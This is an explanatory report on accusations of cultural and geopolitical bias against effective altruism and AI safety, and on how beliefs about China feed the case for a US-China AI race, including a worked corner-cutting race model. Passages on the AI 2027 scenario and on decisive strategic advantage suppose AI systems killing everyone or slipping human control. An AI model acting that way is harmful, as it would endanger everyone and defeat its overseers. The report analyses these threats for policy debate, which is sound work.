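# Charges of cultural and geopolitical bias against effective altruism and AI safety, and their bearing on the AI race with China

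## Who are the effective altruists and the AI-safety community, and what is the AI race?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. It developed in Oxford around 2010, at first mostly among people who wanted to know which charities in poor countries did the most with a donation. Its funders and members have since devoted a great deal of money and work to the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI-safety community is a looser group of researchers, funders, policy staff and forum writers who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics accuse both groups of viewing China and the rest of the world through Western, often American, assumptions. The accusation matters most for the policy argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does.

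The two communities overlap a good deal. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Benjamin Todd (2018) complained that *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement, focused on global health, although he and his colleagues had come to see catastrophic risks and new technologies as more urgent. But many effective altruists still work on malaria or factory farming, and many AI-safety researchers would not call themselves effective altruists. AE Studio, a technology company that also does safety research, surveyed the two groups separately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) describes one questionnaire for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, and another for the wider EA community.

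AI companies employ many people from the AI-safety community. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. But companies have products to sell and investors to satisfy, and parts of the industry have fought the rules that safety advocates want. In 2024 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

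Washington's China hawks see China as the main threat to American power, and they are interested in AI as a weapon or an industry in that contest. They need not believe that AI could escape human control. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Hawks and AI-safety advocates can still want the same policy for different reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and many hawks have called for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. People who worry about catastrophe also disagree among themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction".

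### The organisations

Eight names recur in arguments about these communities.

| Name | What it is | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025) | Foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; a large funder of both EA and AI-safety work | San Francisco |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | Washington |
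| RAND | Policy research institute with old ties to the American military | Santa Monica, California |
| Horizon Fellowship | Programme that places AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks | Washington |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice for people who want to do good | London |
| Anthropic | AI company, maker of the Claude models | San Francisco |
| LessWrong | Web forum on reasoning and, increasingly, on AI | Berkeley, California |
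| EA Forum | The movement's main discussion site, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs | Oxford |

All eight are based in the United States or England. Open Philanthropy's money connects several of them. It funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, Transformer reports, and once made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Transformer discloses that it is connected too. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The money does not seem to have bought favourable coverage, since the article criticises the race framing (the description of AI development as a contest between the United States and China) and lists the foundation's grantees among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

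These communities are small relative to the attention they get. Sarah, a member of the EA Forum's staff, put its logged-in users at 4,500 a month in the year to September 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *CEA is growing again* that 25 per cent more people engaged with its programmes in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

### Who belongs

The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists. Its latest full survey, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent women. Three quarters identified as White, down from 83 per cent in 2018, and about a tenth as Asian. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right, which is a reason to be careful about grouping effective altruists with Washington's hawks.

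Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom, followed by Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. The rest of Europe accounted for 32 per cent, and the rest of the world, including Canada and Australia, for 20 per cent. Low- and middle-income countries together made up about 7 per cent of the sample. About half of those respondents, perhaps seventy people, lived in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines, which hold well over a third of the world's population.

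The cities with the most respondents were London (6.7 per cent), the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7) and Washington (3.8). Most respondents live outside the big hubs, but the committed ones cluster there. In Oxford 72 per cent of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 51 per cent in Washington, 49 per cent in London and 24 per cent in the United States as a whole. Those cities are therefore probably a better guide than the national averages to whose habits of mind shape the movement. Washington's share of respondents has risen over the years, which Elsey and Moss tentatively attribute to a turn towards policy work.

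A volunteer runs an unofficial census of LessWrong users and, in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), describes its demographic questions as the best available view of who uses the site. The 2024 round drew 279 people, down from 3,083 in 2016. Of those who answered each question, 49.3 per cent lived in the United States and 6.9 per cent in the United Kingdom; 77.9 per cent were non-Hispanic White and 4.8 per cent East Asian (thirteen people); and 80.6 per cent were cisgender men. China was not among the fifteen countries with three or more respondents. The census is a poor proxy for the AI-safety community, since only about 15 per cent gave AI as their field of work or study.

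Both samples are self-selected, which is a serious weakness because nobody has a list of all effective altruists and so nobody can work out how far respondents differ from non-respondents. The EA Survey's analysts suspect that less engaged members skip it. Participation fell by roughly 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and a local organiser can inflate a small country's share by getting the whole group to respond. The racial categories come mainly from American usage and may fit badly elsewhere. Still, only an implausibly large number of uncounted members in Asia or Africa would overturn the broad picture of a movement that is mostly White, male and resident in rich Western countries. Critics build on that picture when they charge these communities with bias.

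### Effective altruism in China

Effective altruism has very little visible presence in mainland China. In the EA Forum post *Question about contacting EAs in China*, someone who had found no mainland groups in a directory of Asian groups asked for help and was advised to go through personal connections.

This is partly by choice. In March 2018 Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised the movement against quickly translating its material into Chinese or doing broad outreach in China. He had lived there for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese. He mainly worried about what he called lock-in, where a bad first impression lasts for years. This had happened to 80,000 Hours in Britain and America, where people went on thinking that it mainly told graduates to get rich and give the money away. In China a mistake might also lead to censorship. He also thought that the movement's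 English material was out of date and that mass outreach was a poor way to spread complicated ideas in any language.

Effective altruism's terms were also hard to translate. The first Chinese rendering of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, implied heavy self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could be mistaken for a political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk" closely resembled the title of a computer game. Western effective altruists often promoted charity for Africa, but China had little tradition of such giving, and its law barred foreign non-profits from raising funds in the country.

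In China, Todd wanted the movement to reach a few well-chosen people in person and have them build something local from scratch. He suggested quoting Mozi, the Chinese philosopher who argued for universal concern around 400 BC, instead of Peter Singer. He thought written material could wait until there was a community of about a hundred people to test it on. He later said he might have been too negative about smaller countries with cultures closer to the West, and that he was more in favour of expansion than before. For China, he still recommended starting with a capable native-language team and then investing heavily in it.

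Some people in the movement think the advice did harm. On the funding site Manifund, a donor named Sasha Cooper commented on the *EA Community Building Initiative in China* that community building there seemed to have stalled because of Todd's "single speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting post". Cooper complained that Todd had treated reaching China as a matter of finding the right words, when the movement could have talked with people there and learned from them. A commenter on the EA Forum said that the essay had delayed most translation for many years and called Todd, perhaps not seriously, "the most influential China expert in our community". Neither offers much evidence beyond an impression. Todd thinks the essay had some influence, since people still often ask him about it. Cooper is a little hard on Todd, who had asked for a local movement rather than better translation,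 but is right that Todd's plan only carries ideas into China.

The essay cannot be the whole explanation, because people who went ahead anyway ran into other trouble. In *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*, Arghya describes starting an eight-week EA fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus in September 2022, with advertising that avoided EA vocabulary. Nine of the twelve participants in the final semester attended every meeting, and about four took a charitable giving pledge or a trial version of it. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly but worried about foreign influence because of the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and administrators pressed the group to merge with an existing club. The group paused indefinitely after two semesters. Some participants wanted to carry on, but Arghya advised them to reconsider,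 partly out of doubt that they could explain EA without being misunderstood in a place where students have to worry about being watched.

Other efforts are less visible, including the anonymous group that was raising money on Manifund. It publishes localised writing and gathers its readers into in-person communities. The group says most of its money comes from wealthy individuals in China, and its Manifund page had raised $3,934 of its $70,000 goal. It cites Todd's idea of a movement built locally from scratch, but says it arrived at the same idea independently. People who fundraise anonymously may well avoid surveys too, so the published figures could understate the Chinese membership by an unknown amount.

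*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau, Obeyesekere and colleagues, 2023) listed a handful of effective altruism projects in Hong Kong and a once-active community in Taiwan that had faded after 2017 as its organisers left to study or work abroad. On AI safety, however, Beijing has its own consultancy, Concordia AI, and Chinese scientists and officials have their own debates about the risks.

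### What people mean by the AI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The definition doesn't specify which tasks or which humans, so people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some forecasters expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and help build its successor.

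Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips more easily than the spread of ideas, because the chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Export controls are legal limits on selling these chips and the equipment for making them. In this report, the term mainly means American limits on sales to China.

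The most important term in the argument for racing, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The claim that AI could provide such a lead is much stronger than the claim that it will make countries rich or armies better. The United States had a very large lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not come to dominate the world.

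An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes that finishing first matters greatly. People can describe AI development as such a race whether or not the United States and China are actually racing, and American officials have not always defined winning the same way. Transformer reports that key officials under Joe Biden feared China would reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead adviser on AI under Trump, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. Someone who wants to reach AGI before China wants to keep chips out of the country, while someone who wants the world to run on American technology may be glad to sell them there.

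The security dilemma, an older idea from international relations theory, bears on the AI race. One state takes a step purely for its own safety, such as building up its forces. A rival cannot be sure that the step is defensive, so it builds up its forces too. The first state then takes this response as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight.

The main dates up to the spring of 2026, most of them from Transformer, run as follows.

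- July 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, an American body under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warns that the United States is not sufficiently prepared and recommends tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China. OpenAI releases ChatGPT the next month.
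- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, publishes *Situational Awareness*, which urges a vast American build-out to beat China. Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, which sets out an "entente strategy": a coalition of democracies secures a lead in AI and then offers its benefits to others on terms.
- January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
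- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.
- March 2026: China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes a line about exploring development paths for general AI.
- Spring 2026: The *Wall Street Journal* reports that the two governments are considering official talks on AI.

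## What kinds of bias are they accused of?

People who accuse effective altruists or AI-safety researchers of bias about China make several different charges. Some object to who the members are. Some hear racial imagery in talk of an AI race, and others dislike the habit of treating a country of 1.4 billion people as one player in a game. Still others, mostly on the American right and in the technology industry, think these communities are too kind to China. Evidence for one charge usually does little to support the others, since a movement of Oxford graduates could still describe Chinese politics accurately. Some of the critics were not writing about effective altruists, so it matters whom each of them had in mind.

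### A narrow membership

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to Time, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described the effective altruism movement as "an overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She argued that a few very rich donors had steered AI research towards a hypothetical apocalypse, while the companies they funded released products that harm marginalised people now. She cited Anthropic, which raised $704 million in 2021, most of it from billionaires connected with the movement. She preferred the approach of Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology for Māori under a licence that gives Māori the first benefit of their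 own data.

Her Wired essay never mentions China, so it is a poor source for claims about China. The race she describes is between companies building ever larger models. One could extend her argument to say that a narrow group that worried about the wrong risks may also have picked the wrong rivals, but that claim would need separate evidence.

The membership surveys roughly support her description. A narrow membership is a reason to check the members' beliefs, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. If everyone in a group has had a similar education and reads the same websites, they can share a mistake that none of them has the experience to notice. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. People can repeat a claim about what the Politburo wants from one forum post to the next without anyone who has worked in a Chinese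 ministry reading it. The claim still has to be judged separately from who holds it, and it may well be right.

Gebru's charge would be stronger with evidence that members from other backgrounds rank the problems differently when given the same arguments, but she offers none. The best reply to her is that people well beyond Oxford and San Francisco, including scientists in Beijing, also worry about catastrophic AI. That reply defends the concern with AI risk, but not the belief that America must win the AI race, which those scientists presumably don't share.

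On the EA Forum, the user who reposted the essay proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. Another user thought this would make effective altruists look paranoid. A third thought Gebru was wrong that investors had captured safety research, but believed the best way to prove her wrong was to work on the harms she listed.

### Anti-Asian imagery

Kerry McInerney, who studies race, gender and technology at Cambridge, has made the most developed version of the racial charge. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney argued that race enters the American story of an AI arms race in two ways.

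The first is the idea of a clash of civilisations, which Samuel Huntington made famous in a 1993 essay. Huntington thought that future wars would mainly be between cultures. Governments can bargain over territory or trade but not over their people's identity, so describing the AI race as a contest between civilisations makes cooperation look hopeless before anyone has tried it.

The second kind of bias is a set of older images of Asians. One is the Yellow Peril, the racist Western idea of East Asians as a collective threat. Another is techno-Orientalism, a term that David Morley and Kevin Robins coined in 1995 for Western anxiety about a technologically advanced Japan. McInerney thinks the Yellow Peril is harmful because it conflates a government with its people, so that anyone of Chinese descent can look like an agent of Beijing.

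She collected her material in 2022 and 2023 as a fellow of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. She set daily Google alerts for phrases such as "China US AI competition" and picked out relevant articles from the headlines, mostly American ones. Her best example is a piece by Craig Smith, a journalist who had worked with the National Security Commission on AI. Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". She also quotes an American general, Richard Moore, who thought that his country's military AI was more ethical than its rivals' because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". Her other sources include the commission's 2021 report, remarks by Eric Schmidt, a 2017 Pentagon report and a bill by three Republican senators to deny Chinese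 citizens visas to study science as postgraduates.

None of the texts she criticises comes from effective altruism or the AI-safety community. She relies on people from the safety side as allies, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on the dangers of race rhetoric and a 2015 open letter against a military AI arms race from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Extending her charge to effective altruists would require finding the same imagery in their writing.

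Her method can show that such imagery appears in prominent places, but not how common it is, because she doesn't count examples. Some of her readings are also strained. She hears social Darwinism in Paul Scharre's comparison of military AI to arms races between species, though biologists routinely use "arms race" to describe predators and prey. Americans also talked about beating the Soviet Union in much the same terms, so people can say "we must win" without being motivated by racism.

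The comparison with Japan supports her argument, however. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, yet alarm about its car industry still led to violence. In 1982 two laid-off car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death, blaming him for the lost jobs. McInerney sees a parallel in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A high share is not very surprising in a programme about Chinese spying. The more damaging finding was that the programme drifted from espionage to cases with any connection to China.

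McInerney does not object to criticism of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In an earlier essay for AI Now, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, she condemned the persecution of the Uyghurs and called concern about Chinese state surveillance urgent. A campaign group's guide, *How China threat narratives feed anti-Asian racism and how to fight back*, also separates legitimate criticism of the government from inflated stories of a China threat. A rough way to tell them apart is to replace "China" or "the Chinese" with the name of whoever did the thing. "China detains Uyghurs" can become "The government in Beijing detains Uyghurs", but Smith's sentence about docility can't be changed this way because it blames only a culture. Likewise, someone can oppose handing superintelligence to the CCP on purely political grounds, but treating a researcher as a suspect because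 she was born in Wuhan is hostility to a people. McInerney would add that good intentions do not settle the matter, since she is concerned with the effect of the language, not what its speakers privately believe.

### One actor, or a mirror of America

In their introduction to the AI Now Institute's series of essays on Chinese technology, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak wrote that the dominant accounts reduce China to a single all-powerful state and contrast it with the "democratic West". In their view, this hides the people in China who object, such as gig workers who speak out about their conditions and residents who argue over facial recognition in their housing compounds. It also makes any check on an American company look like help for China. They were criticizing American politicians and technology firms. AI-safety advocates have faced the same claim that regulation helps China, as when Andreessen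 Horowitz cited China in opposing California's safety bill.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Yujia He and Richard Heeks, 2025) reviewed 62 academic publications along with major policy documents. Critics in this literature argued that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and makes both militarisation and a breakdown of research cooperation more likely. The review also gives the case for securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The arguments for it are that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain than missiles, and that armed forces are spending heavily on AI.

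I would not treat the number of critics in He and Heeks's review as evidence, because its search was built on the phrase "AI cold war", which probably attracts people who want to criticise it. The review also doesn't independently support the racial charge, because its passage on race draws on McInerney. But it does complicate the claim that Americans are projecting. It cites the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that China's central government itself presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. Americans who think Beijing sees AI partly as a national contest therefore have some basis for that belief.

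Treating China as one actor is a different mistake from mirror-imaging, which is assuming that a foreign actor has the same aims and beliefs as oneself. Mirror-imaging is nearly the opposite of what McInerney describes. A writer trying not to portray the Chinese as alien may end up assuming that the Politburo thinks like the founders of a San Francisco start-up. Avoiding both of these errors requires evidence about what people in China want. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the leadership has swung between controlling AI and promoting it since 2017, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. That counts against a single fixed plan. The best defence of treating China as one actor is that every model is a simplification, and that a one-party state can override its internal quarrels when the leadership cares enough. This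 simplification is therefore harmless only if the leadership would do so over AI.

### Complaints from inside

Some of the criticism comes from effective altruists themselves. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and long-time member of the movement, has complained in many EA Forum comments that it has a pro-Western and anti-China bias. He thinks effective altruists rely on models of politics that suit Western democracies but fit China or Russia poorly. He also thinks Americans behave as if nobody else could think about the long term, and he doubts that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down.

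Miller has taught online for a Chinese university, where he found people freer to discuss most subjects than Westerners expect. He says he is not a China expert, and his teaching experience is little evidence of what the leadership would do with a lead in AI. He also treats China as a single actor, the habit AI Now complained about, when he predicts that it will retake Taiwan sooner or later and says its ambitions are otherwise modest.

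In August 2023, an AI-safety researcher who signs himself Oly made a narrower complaint. He wrote to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about a sentence in its newsletter. According to the newsletter, China had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Oly asked who this "China" was, since smugglers, private companies and government ministries have different motives and the sentence treated them as a single schemer. He noted that the newsletter's wording about the United States was also loose, but less so.

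One reader agreed with much of this and explained that the looseness matters more for China because forum readers can't fill in the detail for themselves, as they can for American policy, which they know comes out of fights between agencies and parties. The same reader thought Oly played down governments too much, since they subsidise chip-making and restrict exports. Taiwan's government put up half the starting money for TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's best chips. Oly called himself a relative novice in governance and held most of his views weakly. Still, unlike the grander complaints, his quotes a sentence from the AI-safety community that anyone can check.

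### *AI 2027* as a test case

*AI 2027*, a longer text, is a fairer test of the charges. It is a detailed fictional forecast that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It comes from the core of the AI-safety community, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

In AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain races against its domestic competitors and against China, whose leading company is called DeepCent to avoid singling out a real one. During 2026 China's leaders see that they are falling behind, largely for lack of compute. They send all the new chips that China can make or smuggle to one enormous site, which ends up with about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. China also steals American secrets and a finished model, but remains three to six months behind through 2028. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone.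 In the other, AI systems help protesters replace the CCP with an elected government, and the world settles under an order that Washington effectively controls. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this second ending, but the ending reflects a very American idea of a good outcome.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and forecasts that those shares will hold through 2027. American chips are split among rival companies, so the leading American project would have perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's total. If China pooled most of its chips in a single project, that project would have 10 per cent, which is why the American lead in the story is modest.

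The forecast calls this pooling a conservative assumption. It is conservative for a forecast that America wins, because it helps China, but it is a bold claim about Chinese politics. The state would have to put two thirds of the country's advanced chips into one project, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027, while the Americans went on competing with one another. The chip figures show that China could do this, but not that it would want to. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

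Max Harms, one of the scenario's friendlier critics, had similarly objected that China would not "wake up" to a need to catch up. The AI Futures Project listed this objection and briefly answered several of his others, but not this one. Many readers had made the opposite complaint, that the authors underrated Chinese talent, energy and companies, and *Why America Wins* is mainly a reply to them. It praises DeepSeek and says that American and Chinese companies steal ideas from each other. Its authors say they "would be happiest" if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for developing AI responsibly.

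The story offers little support for the charge of racial bias. Its China acts out of fear of falling behind, as any rival might, and the story doesn't attribute this to Confucian culture. The charge of treating China as one actor is stronger, because the story keeps competition within the United States but mostly omits it within China. The charge of mirror-imaging is also fair, since the Chinese leadership "wakes up" by coming to believe roughly what people in San Francisco already believe about AGI.

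Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, later described China differently in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He writes that "the Chinese" mostly do not believe in superintelligence, accept being a year or two behind in models, and plan to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He says this account comes mostly from personal conversations. He no longer assumes that China thinks as the US does, but he still treats it as a single actor.

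### The charge of being soft on China

In December 2025 James Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, made the opposite accusation in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*. He compared effective altruists to Cold War hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. He wrote that their donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, and that one of those fellows was behind Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers. He argued that such rules would restrict American companies while Huawei and other Chinese firms went ahead.

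Others in and around the industry have used China in similar ways. Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation, which Transformer quotes. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that allies of the industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with two Chinese scholars. Some people also suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind American opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving that opposition.

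Alexander's essay is the fullest reply. He estimated that the safety tests in recent American bills might cost a company $25 million, while training a frontier model costs $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent of the training cost, and he allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of demands. On his figures, America has ten times China's compute, so it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's. If the Trump administration sold China the chips it was then considering, the American advantage would fall to about two to one. Yet David Sacks, who strongly opposed safety rules, had worked to loosen the chip controls.

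The comparison weakens the case of critics who want both fewer safety rules and more chip sales. It doesn't fully answer Erwin, whose main example was licensing, because Alexander estimated the cost of only disclosure, testing and some modest additions. Alexander accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American companies substantially. A pause by the United States alone certainly would, though even Pause AI, which he treats as the most extreme group, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A sensible version of Erwin's complaint is that some safety policies might burden American companies more than Chinese ones, so each policy needs to be checked for that.

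But Erwin claims that effective altruists *want* China to win, and he offers very little evidence for this. He cites the movement's principle of helping all of humanity rather than putting family and neighbours first. That principle implies that people in China matter as much as people in the United States, but not that the CCP should control the most powerful technology in the world. An effective altruist who thinks the party treats Chinese people badly has a reason to hope it won't. Erwin conflates the Chinese people with their government. McInerney found the same confusion in the Yellow Peril, but in Erwin's argument it makes concern for the people look like sympathy for the party.

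One community can attract both charges partly because its members disagree. Pause AI wants everyone to stop, while Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the CCP. The critics also have different aims. Those who hope for cooperation with Beijing see support for chip controls as hostility to China, while those who want American companies to build as fast as they can see support for safety rules as surrender. Many people in AI safety support both policies. The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement with China but, failing that, wants much stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

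Being criticized from both sides doesn't show that effective altruists and AI safety advocates have found a sensible middle, because both sides could be partly right. A person can't want both American domination and a Chinese victory, but can misread Beijing's intentions and also support a rule that slows American companies down.

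## How do assumptions about China enter the argument for racing?

People who want the United States to race to AGI rarely state their whole argument. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, complained in a LessWrong post that they usually discuss whether to race and treat the underlying claims as background. The argument needs five premises.

1. A decisive strategic advantage is possible: someone could soon build AI that lets its owner dominate the world. *Not about China.*
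2. China is trying to build such AI, or soon will. *About China.*
3. A Chinese win would be much worse than an American one. *About China.*
4. Racing raises the chance of an American win. *Partly about China, which may respond by speeding up, stealing the results or attacking.*
5. The better chance of winning is worth the added risk of losing control of the AI. *Partly about China, because the worse a Chinese win would be, the more risk it makes sense to run to prevent one.*

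The claim that a Chinese victory would be worse could mean worse for Americans or worse for everyone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a country that races out of self-interest. They note that the moral case for racing requires more, since an American victory would have to be much better for the world. Effective altruists need the moral case because they try to count everyone's interests equally. But people who expect to lose if China wins can easily mistake their own loss for the world's. If these communities have a Western bias, it is likely to show up in this mistake.

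### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. The paper never mentions China, but its model shows why competitors' opinions of each other matter.

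Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so a team can win by being more capable or less careful. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

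The maximum, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams differ a lot in skill and gain little by skimping on safety. When it is close to zero, skimping decides the race, and the teams take no precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out higher values, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

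They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research was close to this case, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level and then one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε.

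- The team's chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting someone else win, is worth s × e, because either AI would work with probability s and e is the difference in value between the two successes. The gain is εse/µ.
- The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has now made its own AI a little more dangerous. The loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or stays at full safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which grows with more enmity (e) and more teams (n).

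The result depends on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the result depends on the gap, Δ, between the best two. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. So the leader chooses that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With µ = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

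| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case, and removes it when there are two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such ignorance is always safest. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close.

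In this model, enmity measures how bad a developer thinks the other side's success would be. An American developer who thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1, and that opinion alone gives the developer a reason to take fewer precautions. Taking fewer precautions increases the danger even if the opinion is mistaken.

The result on information is about capabilities, so it doesn't imply that Americans would be better off not studying China. Better knowledge of what people in China want could make everyone safer if it lowered enmity, but the model includes no uncertainty about what other teams want. It also gives every team the same enmity and assumes they are all trying to win from the start, so it doesn't cover the case where only one side wants to race.

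The model gives some support to people who want America far ahead, because a leader with a comfortable lead can slow down. When everyone has full information and enmity is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one with a gap of 0.6 chooses 0.6. But leads in the model come from luck. A country that tries to gain one by holding its rival back may also raise the rival's enmity, and it would then need a bigger lead to be equally safe.

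### An example with invented numbers

A simpler sum shows how beliefs about China can decide the question. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let d be the chance of a catastrophe that ruins things for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, let q be the chance that one's own side wins. Count one's own win as 1 and the rival's win as v, which is the same thing as 1 − e in the model above. A policy is then worth

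(1 − d)[q + (1 − q)v].

Suppose that racing wins more often but is more dangerous, and that the rival would also slow down if one's own side did.

| Policy | d | q | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.16v |
| Restraint, if the rival slows down too | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 + 0.36v |
| Restraint, if the rival races regardless | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 + 0.48v |

Racing and restraint in the first two rows tie when v, the value of a Chinese win, is 0.5. Racing is better at lower values and restraint at higher ones. Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be worth 0.3 should race (0.69 against 0.65), while someone who thinks it would be worth 0.7 should hold back (0.79 against 0.75), even if they agree completely about the technology and the danger. If the true figure is 0.7 and prejudice has lowered someone's estimate to 0.3, that person will favor racing when restraint is better.

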